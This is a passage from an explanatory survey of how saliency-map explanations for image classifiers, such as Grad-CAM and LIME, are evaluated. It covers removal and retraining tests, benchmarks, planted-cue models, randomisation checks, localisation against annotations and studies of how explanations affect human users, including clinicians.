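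The shape of a heatmap also affects its scores. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, sharper maps scored better on deletion and more spread-out maps scored better on insertion. Reporting only one score can therefore unintentionally favour a method.

Han and colleagues showed that which methods do best depends largely on how the test alters the features. They explained 100 predictions, altered the features that each method ranked as least important, and measured how much the output changed. If the ranking is good, the output should change little. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The pattern was the same when they altered the most important features, and it held across datasets and models.

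The linear wolf detector from earlier shows why. Its weights were 0.4 for pointed ears and 2.5 for snow, and the photo had values of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Change to the feature | Average change in score, ears | Average change in score, snow |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Add noise (standard deviation 1) | 0.32 | 2.0 |

Replacing features with zeros in the test favours LIME, which ranks the ears first, while adding noise favours gradients, which rank the snow first. Picard and colleagues proved a similar result for deletion curves and linear models, where the methods that score best with zeros differ from those that score best with added noise.

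One response is to average over several fillers, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the average colour and a blur. This makes it harder to pick a flattering filler, but the average still depends on which ones the researchers include. Picard and colleagues instead generate a filler for each network, an image that brings all the features in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. They wanted a filler that removes information without making the photo too unrealistic, and none of the existing fillers they tested did both. Many of the existing fillers made the network confidently predict a class even when they covered the entire image.

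### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which lets the network get used to the holes:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photo in the training and test sets.
2. In each photo, replace a fixed share of the most important pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photos and measure its accuracy on the altered test photos.
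4. Repeat this for other shares and several training runs.

If the heatmaps found the important pixels, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing random pixels.

ROAR was first checked on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The test deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with those four last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early as features were removed, so the ranking looked fairly good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

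In one study on ImageNet and two other photo collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods that square or compare gradients over many noisy copies of an image did much better. The study didn't test Grad-CAM or LIME.

Others have run ROAR with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, whose photos are small enough to make retraining practical. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the methods that clearly beat the rest. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), it did slightly better than the paper's own method. With Integrated Gradients, by contrast, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

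The second paper tested whether Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth heatmaps by smoothing its own, and their score rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a heatmap selects scattered pixels for removal, the retrained network can infer them from the pixels left in between. Removing a solid patch of the same size leaves no pixels in between. Grad-CAM's good ROAR results are therefore evidence that it finds regions containing useful information, but weaker evidence that it ranks them more accurately than sharper methods do.

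ROAR also tests a retrained network, not the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original network relies on the muzzle, and every photo also shows the ears. After ROAR removes the muzzle, the new network can learn to use the ears and stay accurate, even though the heatmaps were right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant evidence is gone.

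The computation LIME requires is a serious obstacle. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photos, so explaining each one with 1,000 altered copies would take about 1.3 billion runs of the network before any retraining.

### Benchmarks of many methods

Because different tests give different answers, it helps to run many of them together. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 methods with 20 measures on several networks and datasets, for 7,560 combinations in total. Eleven of the measures concern an explanation's faithfulness, six its stability and three its simplicity. The data included ordinary photos, retina scans, satellite images, 3D medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space.

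On images, LIME came last of the 17 methods on both deletion and insertion, with an average faithfulness rank of about 15. It also did badly on stability. Grad-CAM was average on faithfulness and did well on stability, with an average rank of 6.5. On 3D scans, Grad-CAM's faithfulness was poor, which Klein and colleagues attribute to its coarse heatmaps.

LIME's result differs greatly from the one in Petsiuk and colleagues' table, where it was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM. The two studies used different images, settings and competitors, and LIME's score depends a lot on how well the regions suit the image. Bodria and colleagues found something similar on small images of handwritten digits, where LIME's insertion score was 0.81 while six other methods scored above 0.95. On ImageNet, its insertion score was in the middle of that group. For point clouds, Klein and colleagues gave LIME the best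 average faithfulness rank of the 14 methods that could run on them. These results therefore do not show that LIME is unfaithful in general.

The measures often disagreed. Grad-CAM++ came second on one faithfulness measure for images and sixteenth on another. For Score-CAM and three other methods, agreement between the measures was significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues conclude that using only one or two measures can easily produce a misleading winner. They suggest reporting the average rank together with how much the measures disagree.

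A method can have the best average rank and still be unfaithful, since the other 16 may be worse. Averaging the eleven measures also helps only if their errors differ, and several of them may share errors because they remove pixels in much the same way.

One way to test the measures is to include explanations known to be worthless. If a measure ranks random noise above a real method, either the method or the measure is useless. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 measures on nine real methods and three dummies, such as random heatmaps. Some measures gave such similar results that using both adds little, and the dummies exposed weaknesses in how the measures rank methods.

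### Models with planted cues

Researchers can build a model whose reasons they already know, which gives them something to check an explanation against. The network that couldn't use the bottom of the photo was one example. More often, researchers plant a cue in the training data, such as a coloured square that appears mostly in photos of one class, and check whether the explanation highlights it.

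This only works if the model really learned the cue. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, took small pictures of clothes, pasted them onto photos, and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. To see what a network relied on, they tested it on images with only the clothes and on images with only the cue. The difference between the two accuracies,

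$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothes}} - A_{\text{cue}}$$

is negative when the network does better with the cue alone. With the coloured square, a standard ResNet did better with the cue even when the square matched the class in only half of the training images.

An explanation can highlight a feature with a known location, such as a square or a background. But a tint covers the whole image, as in sepia-toned photos, so a heatmap can't show that the network used it.

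In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the person reading an explanation doesn't know which cue to look for, as happens in practice. They trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues and tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective at revealing a cue the reader didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't.

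Planted-cue tests add a cue, such as a coloured square, to the training images and check whether the explanation highlights it. Most use only models that have learned the cue, so a method that always highlights coloured squares would pass. A fair test should also include models that ignore the cue, and count how often the explanation wrongly indicates that they rely on it.

Passing a planted-cue test is strong evidence that an explanation method can detect cues of that kind, but weaker evidence that it works on ordinary models, which may combine hundreds of small clues that no one planted. People can also deliberately build models that produce misleading explanations, so a method that works on other models may still fail on these.

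### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn about the classes.

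Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures hardly changed when the network's later layers were random. Guided Backpropagation draws edges that are in the photo itself, so they still appear when the network can no longer recognize a wolf, and many of them stay visible in Guided Grad-CAM.

Failing the randomization test is a serious warning for anyone who takes the picture as evidence of what the network learned, but passing it shows much less. In the example with one feature map of four cells, Grad-CAM's values were wrong for every cell, yet replacing the head's weights with random numbers would still change them, because it would change the average weight. LIME could hardly fail the test, since it gets all its information about the model from the model's outputs.

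Later papers criticised the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some failures are due to the images used. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, which would make their heatmaps similar. Some of the original conclusions no longer held on tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed themselves.

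*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports two more problems with this test. Uninformative, noise-like heatmaps can get excellent scores because noise changes completely each time. When only the later layers are randomized, strong feature maps from earlier layers stay strong and tend to influence the output, so a faithful heatmap should keep some of its old shape. The test is useful for catching methods that ignore the model, but a method whose heatmap changes more isn't necessarily better.

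Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) combined these checks in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*. They trained a small network to recognise hand signs and tested its Grad-CAM heatmaps with deletion, insertion and randomised weights. They concluded that its predictions depend on the signing hand. The checks support this, but they don't rule out other influences. The network's accuracy was 96.37% on the usual test images and 85.18% on people who weren't in its training photos. It may therefore have partly learned the particular hands or surroundings in those photos, and a heatmap over the hand wouldn't reveal that.

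### Overlap with human annotations

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with a box or outline a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box or outline. Relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside.

These tests are cheap and easy to understand, but they measure plausibility, since a heatmap that correctly highlights the snow gets no credit.

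*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME hit the object in 92.6% of cases in the pointing game, compared with 55.6% for plain gradients. On pixel flipping, a removal test in which lower scores are better, LIME scored 6.37 and gradients 6.33. A superpixel usually covers a solid part of an object, so LIME's strongest value often lands inside the outline, whereas the strongest single gradient can be a stray pixel. LIME's lead in the pointing game is therefore weak evidence that it describes the network better than gradients do.

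In medicine, localisation can matter to users because a doctor may use the heatmap to find disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists, for ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located the findings significantly less well than another radiologist did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. The study shows that doctors shouldn't use these heatmaps to locate disease, but it can't show whether the heatmaps were unfaithful, because the networks may have used other parts of the X-ray.

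Some researchers train networks to improve localisation because it is easy to measure. Two papers from late 2026 show why this training does not necessarily make explanations more faithful.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to classify tumours in 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Half of the networks had an extra training goal, that the Grad-CAM heatmap should move along with the scan when someone flips or crops it. The goal didn't use the tumour outlines. The table gives averages over five divisions of the patients into training and test groups:

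| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of superpixels (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose clearly. Of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same, and the changes were no larger than the typical variation between the five divisions. Akter and colleagues used one dataset and one random seed, so the extra goal might still improve faithfulness elsewhere, but here better localisation was not evidence of better faithfulness.

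A good heatmap might not cover the tumour in these scans, because earlier work had shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from the rest of the image, for instance from which slice of the head it shows. For pituitary tumours, the networks were over 94% accurate, while the heatmap's peak lay inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The heatmaps may be inaccurate, or they may correctly show that the networks use other parts of the image.

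Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on their pictures of clothes with several extra goals. Some goals penalised gradients that highlighted anything outside the clothes. These raised the share of the explanation inside the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Another goal, which did not use the explanations, was to classify the clothes with the background removed. It improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points and was the most reliable way to make networks rely on the clothes, provided that the cue could be separated from them.

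The first kind of goal changes the explanation more than the network's behaviour. Training rewards the network for having its gradients in the right place, which it can do while still using the coloured square. Plausibility also improved most for gradient methods, which resemble the explanation used in training, and less consistently for LIME, although both described the same networks.

Faithfulness scores did not track plausibility or the model's behaviour. When the background was strongly predictive, training on clothes alone made the ResNet more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six explanation methods scored lower for faithfulness on a removal test. This can happen because the original network's strategy of relying on the background was simple and easy to explain.

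### Tests with people

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone. The experiments with people in the original Grad-CAM and LIME papers mostly tested whether participants could choose the better of two models or notice one known problem. Later studies used more demanding tasks.

One important goal is for users to accept a model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones, which *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) calls appropriate trust. If a model is right 80% of the time and an explanation persuades users to accept every prediction, they trust the model more but still accept all its errors. Löfström and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier surveys and found no agreed threshold for good enough appropriate trust.

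In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether a network had labelled photos correctly. Some participants saw heatmaps, including ones from Grad-CAM, and others saw similar photos from the training data. On ordinary ImageNet photos, heatmaps were no more effective than the similar photos. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone. Scores from tests such as deletion and the pointing game were poor predictors of how well people did.

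The dog result probably occurs because, when a network confuses two similar breeds, its heatmap covers the dog's face whether the label is right or wrong. A person who doesn't know the breeds can't use that heatmap to check the label, but can compare the dog with other photos of the breed. *HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, reports a similar result from studies with nearly 1,000 participants. Explanations from four methods, including Grad-CAM, made people trust even incorrect predictions and didn't help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

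Explanations can help people learn how a model behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues showed more than a thousand people a classifier's predictions, with or without heatmaps, then asked them to predict its output for new photos unaided. Heatmaps helped people predict the output of a classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. They didn't help in another task, where people had to understand the mistakes of a network trained on ImageNet.

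The difference fits what heatmaps can show. They can reveal a rule about location, such as relying on the snow, which people can then apply to the next photo. They are less suited to showing why a model confuses two kinds of fox, because the features it mistakes are in the same place. The wolf example is popular in papers about explanations, including LIME's, partly because it suits these explanations.

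In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed participants the predicted labels and attributions from dog classifiers, some of which had deliberate faults, and asked whether they would recommend each classifier for use. Participants failed to identify the faulty models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the labels were right.

The randomised study *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of an effect on professionals. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American hospitals. They read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw an AI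 model's predictions, and about half of the participants saw heatmaps with them. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

| What participants saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predictions from a normal model | +2.9 |
| The same, with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Predictions from a biased model | −11.3 |
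| The same, with heatmaps | −9.1 |

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by much more than the normal model raised it. Adding heatmaps, which were meant to help people notice the bias, improved accuracy by about two percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The study used written cases, so clinicians might behave differently with a patient in front of them. Most had little experience with such explanations, so training might help.
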